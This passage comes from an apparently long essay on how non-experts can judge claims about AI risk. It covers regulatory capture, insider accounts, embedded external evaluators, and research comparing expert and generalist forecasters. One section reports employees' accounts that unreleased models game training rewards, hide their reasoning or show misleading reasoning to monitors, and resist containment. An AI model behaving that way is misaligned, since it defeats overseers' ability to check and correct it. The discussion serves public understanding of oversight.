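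David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, favours a third explanation. He calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. He argues that fixed costs burden small companies more than large ones. If an audit costs 20 million dollars, a company with sales of 20 billion spends a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a start-up with sales of 20 million spends all of its revenue. VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as saying that such rules cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. They add that safety advocates have long worried about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

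In September, Sacks had already told the companies that they were the frontier and could simply agree not to build superintelligence (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He said they should stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and stop seeking an approval process that would replace product liability, under which companies pay for harm their products cause.

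The challenge is fair, but a refusal to slow down would not by itself show that a company is insincere. A chief executive who truly feared AI might keep going if stopping would probably let a more careless rival take the lead. Liability is also a weak deterrent against the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for a disaster that killed a large share of humanity.

The capture charge concerns who benefits from a rule, not whether the danger is real. A restaurant chain might lobby for expensive kitchen inspections because they would close its smaller competitors, and the city's kitchens might still be filthy. A novice can test the charge by reading the proposed law. Start-ups have little to fear if it covers only the few companies training the most capable models, but Sacks has a strong case if every small developer needs the same audit as Anthropic.

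The same person can have several of these motives at once. For a chief executive's call for regulation, a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2 is perhaps reasonable. A ratio of 3 seems too generous because the call brings some benefits, and 1 seems too harsh because the delays cost money and private remarks don't serve as advertising. The ratio should rise if a company gives up much more without waiting for its rivals.

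### Critics have interests too

Sacks has interests of his own. He serves a president who has called the concerns exaggerated. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports him saying that fear of AI is "becoming a panic", a claim that supports his own side's policy.

Outside scientists and campaigners may have less money at stake than the founders of AI companies, but they have careers and reputations to protect. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and changing their minds would be humiliating. Bengio's LawZero received government funding to build safe AI, work that would seem less urgent if ordinary AI turned out to be safe. LeCun's company is betting on a different kind of AI, so he gains if people think present systems are a dead end. Narayanan and Kapoor are known for the view that AI is a normal technology. Gebru's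 institute studies harm that AI is already causing, and it competes for attention with people who talk about extinction.

Goldman worries more about biases that a whole research community shares than about one person's financial interests. Researchers who need funding may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. Those whose field competes with neighbouring fields for money and recognition may apply laxer standards to their own field's results. Such biases are hard for a novice to detect, because colleagues who share them will confirm one another's claims.

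The Talking Points Memo commentator suspects bias in the small circle of writers cited in the RAND report, who write about the same subject and share an ideology. But a shared ideology does not show that their arguments fail, and people who dislike that ideology are biased too.

An interest matters most when it determines in advance what someone will say. An organisation that exists to campaign against superintelligence would probably issue a warning this month whatever the latest tests had shown, so the warning itself is almost no evidence about the risk. The same is true of a dismissal from a blogger who has built an audience by mocking AI hype. Both may still offer good arguments or point to facts that anyone can check, and those deserve attention whoever supplies them.

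Goldman says novices may use evidence about two experts' interests when those interests differ noticeably. The interests of the leading voices on AI risk often don't differ that much. Hinton, who gave up his job at Google to speak freely, probably has less to gain than most, but he also has a public reputation to protect.

### What only insiders can see

Builders sometimes know things that no outsider could. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. In internal tests, the models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain or control.

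The sources described two problems. Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets a reward for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating. Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models now show less of it, and some have hidden it entirely or written a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some employees think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

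An outside scientist who finds today's public models easy to control has not tested the models these employees are describing, so the scientist's reassurance about them is a guess based on weaker systems. A novice has good reason to give more weight to people who saw an internal test when the question is what the model did in it, especially if their account embarrasses their employer. Several of the employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. That is hard to explain as marketing, though anonymous employees risk less than named ones and a reader cannot investigate their motives.

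Part of what they said can now be checked. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. The proof is strong evidence that the companies' internal models are far ahead of the public ones, but it is no evidence that the models are hard to control, because an obedient model could have found the same proof.

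Insiders can also misread the evidence they have. A patient feels the pain, but the doctor usually knows better what it means. Similarly, after Anthropic discovered the encryption attack, outside experts added that it needs an impractical amount of computing power. They still took the finding seriously enough to set up an emergency review group. Intelligence analysts face the same problem with classified information. An AI company employee may be right that a model hid its reasoning in a test but wrong about why.

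Companies also decide when the public hears bad news. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a detailed outside report in late August. Another company had noticed the attack and could have told the public. If the agents had caused damage only inside OpenAI, outsiders would have depended on OpenAI or its staff to tell them.

A company's silence is more reassuring if it reports its failures quickly. Suppose a company discloses 80 percent of serious incidents within three months. Three months of silence are then five times as likely if no serious incident happened as if one did (1 ÷ 0.2), which is quite reassuring. If it discloses only 30 percent that quickly, the silence is about 1.4 times as likely (1 ÷ 0.7).

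### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees can make a company's silence more informative by speaking up when the company does not. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2 October 2026) covered the dismissals and reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

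A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not specify what the researchers had done.

The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed the three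 for putting safety before its short-term interests. The researchers feared that the way the company spoke about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Someone whose job is to share information with an evaluator could share too much, and a company could enforce a sensible rule more harshly against people who had annoyed it. Each side has an obvious interest in its own version, so a novice would need to see the policy and the messages to choose between them. Neither the company's general statement nor the researchers' good intentions can replace that evidence.

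Whoever was right, if other employees concluded that they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, some of them will say less. Their silence then becomes weaker evidence of safety, as it does when a company is slow to report incidents. OpenAI could limit this damage by publishing exactly what its staff may tell evaluators.

### Letting outsiders check

For years, outside testers mostly examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. The danger can also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors watch every copy of the model. And a model may recognise a test and behave better than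 usual. Apollo, a company that tests AI systems for deception, concludes that evaluators need to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has been preparing to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its reasons do not depend on who does the evaluating.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was starting work with such access. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators examine the evidence and tell the public their conclusions. A novice who could never inspect the evidence can then compare the company's claims with the evaluators'.

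OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the arrangement with Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo will examine four claims about whether OpenAI's models work against their developers:

- training did not reward them for doing so
- tough tests do not provoke them into it
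- they have not attempted it during use inside the company
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

These claims are much easier to check than a promise that OpenAI has its models under control. An evaluator can look for rewards in the training data and attempts in the company's logs, then report which claim failed.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Those explanations matter to readers because a report with many gaps is weaker evidence of safety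 than one with few.

Mowshowitz praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give them the same access as employees. METR, for example, will choose its own priorities, but only within one large training run and with the access OpenAI has agreed to. Another evaluator, Goodfire, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

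METR appears to have more freedom at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that METR's six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. So METR could presumably warn the public of a danger but have to leave out some of the details others would need to judge how serious it is.

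Some critics doubt that METR can restrain Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties. Sacks has also questioned METR's independence.

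METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, but readers still have to give its word less weight because of them. Amodei compared evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on the point that matters most to Gyges, because a bank, unlike an AI company, cannot send its supervisor away. Until a law gives evaluators a right to stay, the best available sign of their independence will be a published finding that hurts the company that let them in.

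Money is another difficulty. Anthropic's announcement says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars in evaluation over five years. This shared plan gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. A levy on all AI companies, paid out by a public body, would remove the direct financial link between evaluators and the companies they evaluate.

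Access is also of little use to evaluators who cannot interpret what they see. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, wants evaluators to have expertise and use tests that others can repeat. If two teams run the same test and get different results, even a novice can tell that the difference needs explaining.

Whistleblower laws would help people who know about a danger to report it. They forbid employers from punishing staff for reporting certain dangers to certain recipients, typically a regulator. A regulator that can demand records can then check the report, whereas newspaper readers cannot check an anonymous quotation. Because these laws protect honest mistakes as well as accurate warnings, a protected report justifies an investigation but does not prove that the danger exists.

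How much whistleblower laws help depends largely on whom they allow employees to tell. A law that covered only reports to the government would not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, a private organisation. Protection against dismissal also leaves other pressures in place. An employee who owns shares in an AI company could still lose a lot of money if a warning frightened investors.

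## Do subject experts forecast better than skilled generalists?

An evaluator inside an AI company can report what a model did last month, but judging whether AI will cause a catastrophe requires forecasting, and subject experts do not always forecast well. For more than ten years, admirers of generalist forecasters have said that the best of them predict world events better than specialists, even specialists with access to secret intelligence. There is less evidence for this than the claim's fame suggests, and much of it depends on how researchers combined people's forecasts before scoring them. If the claim is true of wars and epidemics, a novice has some reason to prefer generalists on AI too.

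### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade real forecasts with the Brier score, as Huang did with the simulated ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question. Someone who says 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so one miss at 90 percent adds as much to the total score as 81 hits.

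A forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70 percent chance of happening. If she says 70 percent, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 100 percent, it is 0.3 × 1 = 0.30, which is worse.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, partly because studies calculate them differently. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, add up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question compared with counting only one answer. Some questions are also much easier than others. To compare experts and generalists fairly, both groups need to answer the same questions at about the same time.

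### How pooling changes the result

Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01, with a mean of 0.07. If a researcher instead scores the median forecast, 0.8, the error is 0.04, which is 43 percent lower. If a group of three specialists and a group of three generalists both gave these forecasts, a researcher who scored the specialists individually and the generalists by their median would conclude that the generalists were much more accurate.

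Pooling forecasts usually helps because people err in different directions and some of the errors cancel. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues collected forecasts of disease outbreaks from 562 volunteers in 2019 and early 2020 for *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (2021). On 54 of the questions, they compared several ways of using the same answers.

| What the researchers scored | Brier score |
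|---|---|
| Equal probabilities for every possible answer | 0.465 |
| Individual forecasters, on average | 0.466 |
| The simple average of everyone's forecasts | 0.331 |
| The average of the most recent 30 percent of forecasts | 0.276 |
| The full pooling method | 0.245 |

The typical volunteer did no better than someone who treated every answer as equally likely, but the pooled forecast beat every individual. Using the full method instead of the simple average cut the error by 26 percent.

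The full method gave more weight to people who had been accurate before and who updated their forecasts often. It then dropped the older forecasts, averaged the rest and pushed the result away from 50 percent, a step researchers call extremizing. Mellers and colleagues give the example of raising a pooled forecast from 70 to 90 percent.

How far to extremize a combined forecast depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Suppose five people each know a different reason to expect a strike, and each puts its chance at 70 percent. Someone who knew all five reasons would be more confident than that. If all five had read the same newspaper article, 70 percent would be about right. The value of agreement among experts similarly depends on their independence.

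### Tetlock's experts and dilettantes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions in the 1980s after noticing that eminent analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going. He gathered economic and political predictions that he could later check from an increasingly wide range of experts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He eventually had tens of thousands of probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported that specialists barely outperformed a chimpanzee throwing darts. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, written by members of a later Tetlock project, adds that people often struggled to beat simple statistical models even in their own areas of expertise.

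The main experiment in Tetlock's book compared experts on a region or subject with experts on something else, but many readers remember the book as showing that clever amateurs match experts. Tetlock called the experts from other fields "dilettantes", although they too had doctorates, and he defined the word only in the last appendix. In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) report discovering this when they went back to the book. They also point out that the experts did far better than undergraduates, and that nobody had yet identified a group of skilled amateur forecasters whom Tetlock could have tested.

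*Expert Political Judgment* is good evidence that a specialist on Russia predicts Russian politics little better than a specialist on Brazil does, but it provides no evidence about how either would compare with a superforecaster. Tetlock also found that "foxes", who drew on many theories and sources, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explained everything with one big idea.

### The Good Judgment Project

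Between 2011 and 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five teams of researchers to compete at predicting world events. The teams answered questions that intelligence analysts face, such as whether navies would clash in the South China Sea. Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and others ran one of the teams, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers from around the world and won in all four years. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) put the total at more than a million forecasts on over 500 events.

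The project's researchers also ran experiments. They randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course on probability, which taught them to look for similar past cases and avoid overconfidence. Trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate each year than untrained ones. The researchers put some volunteers into online teams of about 10 to 15 people, and these teams beat people working alone every year of the tournament.

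Each year the researchers named the most accurate 2 percent superforecasters and put them in teams together. Most would have fallen back the following year if they had only been lucky, but they kept doing well, so at least part of their success was skill. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes Tetlock's comparison of these teams with the crowd, ordinary teams and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people bet on events, so a contract that pays a dollar if an event happens costs about 60 cents when traders think it 60 percent likely. Ordinary teams had Brier scores, a measure of forecasting error, about 10 percent lower than the crowd's. The markets' scores were about 20 percent lower than the ordinary teams', and the superforecaster teams' scores were 15 to 30 percent lower than the markets'. Combined, these figures mean the superforecaster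 teams had an error 39 to 50 percent lower than the crowd's.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov et al., 2024) found that small groups of elite forecasters outperformed larger groups of less accomplished ones.

Mellers and colleagues found that volunteers who knew more about politics were more accurate, as were those who reasoned well with numbers and were open to changing their minds. This finding doesn't compare generalists with specialists, but the best generalists were probably closer to well-informed amateurs than to people who knew nothing about the subject.

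### Where the 30 percent figure came from

On 1 November 2013, David Ignatius wrote in the Washington Post that the tournament's top forecasters had performed about 30 percent better than the average intelligence analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. He attributed the finding to a participant in the project. Popular accounts soon turned the figure into the claim that amateurs with an internet connection could beat the CIA.

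Later writers usually supported the claim with an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, the IARPA official who ran the tournament, and three colleagues. But Luis Enrique Urtubey De Césaris and Marc Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, note that fewer than a fifth of the study's questions had closed when Ignatius published his column. They suggest he might have seen the previous year's data, but say they don't know.

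Goldstein and colleagues compared a prediction market inside the intelligence agencies, where analysts with security clearance traded, with the Good Judgment Project's best pooling method on 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The pooling method combined forecasts from thousands of ordinary volunteers and a few dozen superforecasters. It weighted people by their past accuracy, expertise and psychological test results, then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 percent. The market scored 0.23 and the pool 0.15, about 35 percent lower.

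The comparison has several problems:

- The analysts had an ordinary market with few trades, while the volunteers had a pooling method that researchers had refined for years.
- Goldstein and colleagues picked the best of about 20 methods after seeing the results, although they say that several others came within 2 percent of it.
- They scored forecasts by averaging over the days a question was open, which can reward unduly high probabilities on events that might happen early. The project's volunteers competed under this rule and could adapt to it, but the analysts traded under a different one.
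- There was no pool of superforecasters alone.

The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market for ordinary volunteers, which allows a fairer comparison with the analysts' market. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (Leech and Yagudin, 2023), a later article for the Institute for Progress, puts the volunteers' advantage there at 10 percent, too small to be statistically significant. Without the more sophisticated pooling, the average for the project's forecasters was notably worse than the analysts' market. In the same study, the volunteers therefore lost, roughly tied or won by 35 percent, depending on how their answers were combined.

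Some of the confusion came from the researchers themselves. A 2017 paper by Mellers and others said, citing Goldstein, that superforecasters had outperformed analysts by roughly 30 percent. In 2022, a representative of Good Judgment confirmed to Leech and Yagudin that the study contained no such comparison. In the interview that AI Impacts quotes, Tetlock says more carefully that the project as a whole beat the analysts' market by 25 or 30 percent.

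Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect argument for the superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters had their own prediction market, which did not differ significantly in accuracy from the pooling method Goldstein had tested. If the pool beat the analysts one year and the superforecasters matched the pool the next, the superforecasters would presumably have beaten the analysts too. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the analysts would have done no better in the fourth year, and nobody compared the two groups.

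It is also unclear how many analysts were answering questions about their own subjects. In a comment on the 2022 review, Christian Ruhl, who co-wrote a paper on forecasting in government, imagines a specialist on the Horn of Africa trying to predict the price of the rouble. Some analysts may have treated the market as a game or a chance to try something new.

### What Leech and Yagudin found

Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin run Arb, a research consultancy, and Yagudin is a successful forecaster. For their 2022 review, they looked for every study that compared forecasters with experts. They were 99 percent confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95 percent confident that they beat simple statistical models. They found surprisingly few studies on whether forecasters beat experts, and many of those were poorly reported.

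**Intelligence reports.** Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the analysts' market with the agencies' written reports. The reports used phrases such as "it is likely that", so readers had to estimate what probability each author meant. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, questioned their conclusion that the market was more accurate. Leech and Yagudin highlight his finding that readers who forecast better themselves also extracted better forecasts from the reports, with a correlation of 0.98 across five readers. The study may therefore have measured the readers' skill as much as the reports' accuracy.

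Another study collected 152 forecasts from the analysts' market, individual intelligence experts and Intrade, a public betting site. Intrade scored so well that its typical forecast must have been below 4 percent or above 96 percent. Leech and Yagudin suspect that the questions were easy or the result was luck. They had a similar doubt about predictions of US Supreme Court cases, because it was unclear whether the forecasters had done better than always predicting a reversal. The court reversed about 80 percent of the decisions it reviewed that term.

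**Disease outbreaks.** Leech and Yagudin considered the study by Sell and colleagues the best available, and concluded that health professionals and skilled forecasters did about equally well. The 562 volunteers included 132 people whom the forecasting company Hypermind had recruited and vetted over several years. Only 11 of those 132 reported a background in health. Of the ten best forecasters, seven had a health background and five came from Hypermind. The winner was one of the few public-health professionals in Hypermind's group.

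People with a health background made up 69 percent of the volunteers and 70 percent of the top ten, so their training gave them no visible advantage. Hypermind's forecasters made up 23 percent of the volunteers but half of the top ten. That suggests forecasting skill mattered more, but ten people are too few to rule out luck.

Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of the disease study. The forecasters were about 3 percent more accurate. If the experts' pooled score had been 0.25, the forecasters' would have been a little over 0.24, a far smaller difference than Sell and colleagues got by changing the pooling method. Experts who also had forecasting experience did best. Leech and Yagudin add that the experts had volunteered to forecast, so the gap between good forecasters and ordinary experts could be larger.

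Their 2023 article is somewhat more favorable to generalists than the review. They suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10 percent or more over experts with no training in probability, but they warn that research offers little evidence on whether the best forecasters beat the best experts.

Studies of COVID-19 are consistent with a modest role for expertise. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises a British study from early in the pandemic, in which experts and laypeople both underestimated cases and deaths, but the experts were more accurate and had a better sense of how uncertain they were. Experts therefore probably forecast better than ordinary members of the public, but the gap is smaller between experts and people chosen for their forecasting scores.

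### Specialists and generalists together

Warren Hatch, the chief executive of Good Judgment, replied to the 2022 review that it was hard to draw conclusions about superforecasters from research that mostly did not include them. He also objected to treating the two groups as rivals, and said the question should be about superforecasters "and" experts because combining them produces the best results. Good Judgment sells forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in this view, but independent evidence also supports it.

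In *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, researchers pooled the two-week forecasts of self-described experts separately from everyone else's. Both pools did worse than the combined crowd, and for case numbers the experts' error was 6 percent higher. The pools' small size may explain some of this, since there were typically only about eight experts and eleven non-experts. Mellers and colleagues describe stronger evidence for combining sources from six US presidential elections, where averaging the predictions of experts, polls, statistical models and a betting market was more accurate than using any one of the four.

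Scores also help people find good advisers. Leech and Yagudin point out that anyone can look up a forecaster's record in seconds. Even if the best expert is better than the best forecaster, a novice who cannot identify that expert may be choosing between an excellent forecaster and an average expert. Ruhl thinks the main promise of forecasting platforms is that they could identify real experts more reliably than a doctorate does.

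People also need more than a probability. The superforecaster Michael Story recalled that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, valued forecasts less than explanations of how the disease was spreading. Someone designing a building to survive earthquakes needs a geologist, even if a generalist is better at guessing when the next earthquake will come.

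### When knowing the subject should help

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic* notes that the accuracy of experts' quick judgments depends heavily on their field and on what they are judging. Specialists learn most from experience when they find out quickly whether they were right. A meteorologist who gives rain a 70 percent chance finds out the next day whether it rained and makes hundreds of such forecasts a year, while a specialist on one country's military coups may see two in a career.

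Stable patterns also help specialists. Mellers and colleagues contrast psychiatrists, who can draw on test results from thousands of patients, with analysts of the Syrian civil war, which closely resembles few other wars. But stable patterns help statistical formulas too, and these are specialists' strongest competitor. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians with formulas that used the same information, and the formulas almost always did as well or better. In such fields, it may be best for specialists to decide what to measure and for a formula to combine the measurements.

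A generalist may not understand what a highly technical question means. Leech and Yagudin gave research mathematics as an example, and said that untrained intuition fails quickly in physics. They also thought specialist knowledge could matter a good deal in machine learning, and suggested recruiting competent researchers who enjoy forecasting, although they gave this advice only a 40 percent chance of being right.

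Secret information can also be decisive. US intelligence officials began warning in early December 2021 of a notable risk that Russia would invade Ukraine, and later called the risk very high. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did not put the chance above 50 percent until mid-February 2022. But one of the earliest warnings about COVID-19 came from an anonymous Metaculus user, while many public-health experts were playing down the risk.

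Nobody has had quick feedback or a stable pattern to learn from in forecasting AI catastrophe, because it has never happened. But specialists do have an advantage on some narrower questions, such as whether a new training method will stop a model from cheating. That question is technical, and the best evidence may be inside a company. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions much closer to whether governments will agree on limits before a certain date.

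### AI systems as forecasters

By 2026, generalist forecasters also had to compete with AI forecasters. An AI forecaster is usually a language model inside a program that makes it search for news, look up similar past cases, produce several estimates and combine them. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) described the excitement at a conference on prediction markets, where the founder of one start-up said his system had turned $35 into $2 million by betting. Stories like this are weak evidence, since founders whose systems lost money have less reason to tell anyone.

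Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gave better evidence. Tetlock is the institute's president, and ForecastBench is its ongoing test of AI systems. The superforecasters scored ahead of the best AI system, from Cassi AI, but if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 41 percent of the time. The results for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically compatible with equal accuracy.

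Harford reports scores as of the autumn, on a scale where perfect foresight gets 100 and answering 50 percent to every question gets 50. Superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. Language models with no special tuning scored a little over 61, so someone who just asks a chatbot should not expect a forecast as good as a superforecaster's. Even the best score is modest, since a forecaster would get 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to each of a series of events that all happened.

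In early 2026, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had already disputed what such a result would mean, listing objections from superforecasters. They said the human scores came from a single round in 2024, so AI systems were answering different questions and the institute had to adjust for difficulty. Many questions concerned data such as share prices, where machines have an advantage because they can look things up. And with new AI entries every two weeks, one would eventually beat the human score by luck.

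The second objection is now much weaker. Good Judgment pointed out at the time that superforecasters were far ahead on questions taken from prediction markets, which more often need judgment about unusual events. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on those questions too. The problem with the old human scores remains, and the institute says its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

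Metaculus avoids that problem by regularly setting a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had won by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Pooling also matters for AI systems, since a team of all 274 lost by about 12 points.

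The superforecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks they are close. He used to believe that forecasting depended on a feel for how things tend to go, which people get from living. He now thinks people often rely on that feel because they lack time for proper research, whereas an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but he warns that recent tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

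Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes further and says that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. Given Wilson's results, it seems fair to say that the best systems equal those people, but premature to say that they beat them. Alexander also identifies a weakness on conditional questions that matters more for policy. These questions ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as whether a loss of control over AI would become less likely if governments required a delay between models. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind the best superforecasters on them. He adds that AI progress is an unusual subject because the best human and AI forecasters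 have both underestimated it year after year.

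## Who has forecast AI progress most accurately?

Forecasts of AI progress test experts and generalists more directly than forecasts of wars or epidemics, because both groups have written predictions about AI and many can now be checked. Most of these predictions concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. These forecasts can help a novice decide whom to ask about how capable AI will become, which is the first step on the path to catastrophe, but they are little help with the later steps.

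### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. The forecasters came from Hypermind, the company whose recruits had forecast disease outbreaks well, and each question carried $5,000 in prizes. They predicted the best score any AI system would reach by the end of June in each of the next four years. One of the benchmarks, MATH, consisted of math contest problems, and the best system at the time solved 6.9 percent of them.

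*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasts for June 2022 with actual results on four AI benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, forecasters expected the best system to score 12.7 percent, but it scored 50.3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers high-school to postgraduate subjects, they expected 57 percent and the best system scored 68. Both results were far outside the range they had thought likely. They also somewhat underestimated progress on a video benchmark, but overestimated progress on a test of how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

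The 50.3 percent result appeared on the day the MATH question closed. The previous record was about 7 percent, so if the result had come out a day later, the same forecast would have looked slightly too optimistic. The timing doesn't entirely excuse the forecasters, though, because Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record and a particular interest in AI, to predict the MATH score for 2026. Its members gave only about a 25 percent chance of a score above 50.3 percent.

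No AI researchers had registered forecasts to compare with those of Hypermind's generalists. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse, partly because someone had told his group that the MATH benchmark was so far beyond AI's abilities that it was pointless.

A year later, Steinhardt changed his mind about experts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023) ranks the Metaculus crowd first, slightly ahead of Steinhardt himself, who had entered his own forecasts in July 2022. The AI experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 contest about threats to humanity, rank third, followed by the superforecasters in the same tournament and then Hypermind's forecasters. Steinhardt thought the experts did better this time partly because he was judging formal predictions with a little money attached, whereas his earlier impression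 came from hallway conversations. If he is right, an expert's considered written forecast deserves more weight than the same expert's remark in an interview.

The ranking is shaky. It covers only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt, who compiled it, was one of the forecasters being ranked. The XPT had not asked about 2023, so he compared its forecasts for 2024 with newer ones from Metaculus. In the first round of the XPT, the superforecasters were 95 percent sure that the MATH score would be below 55 percent in 2024, apparently because they had missed a recent result that had raised it to 50 percent. The experts may simply have heard about that result in time.

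A participant in both contests said they skipped the MMLU question because they had known the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 months before the public did. Contests like these therefore probably understate what insiders could predict, since the insiders who know most have to keep quiet.

### When AI researchers put dates on milestones

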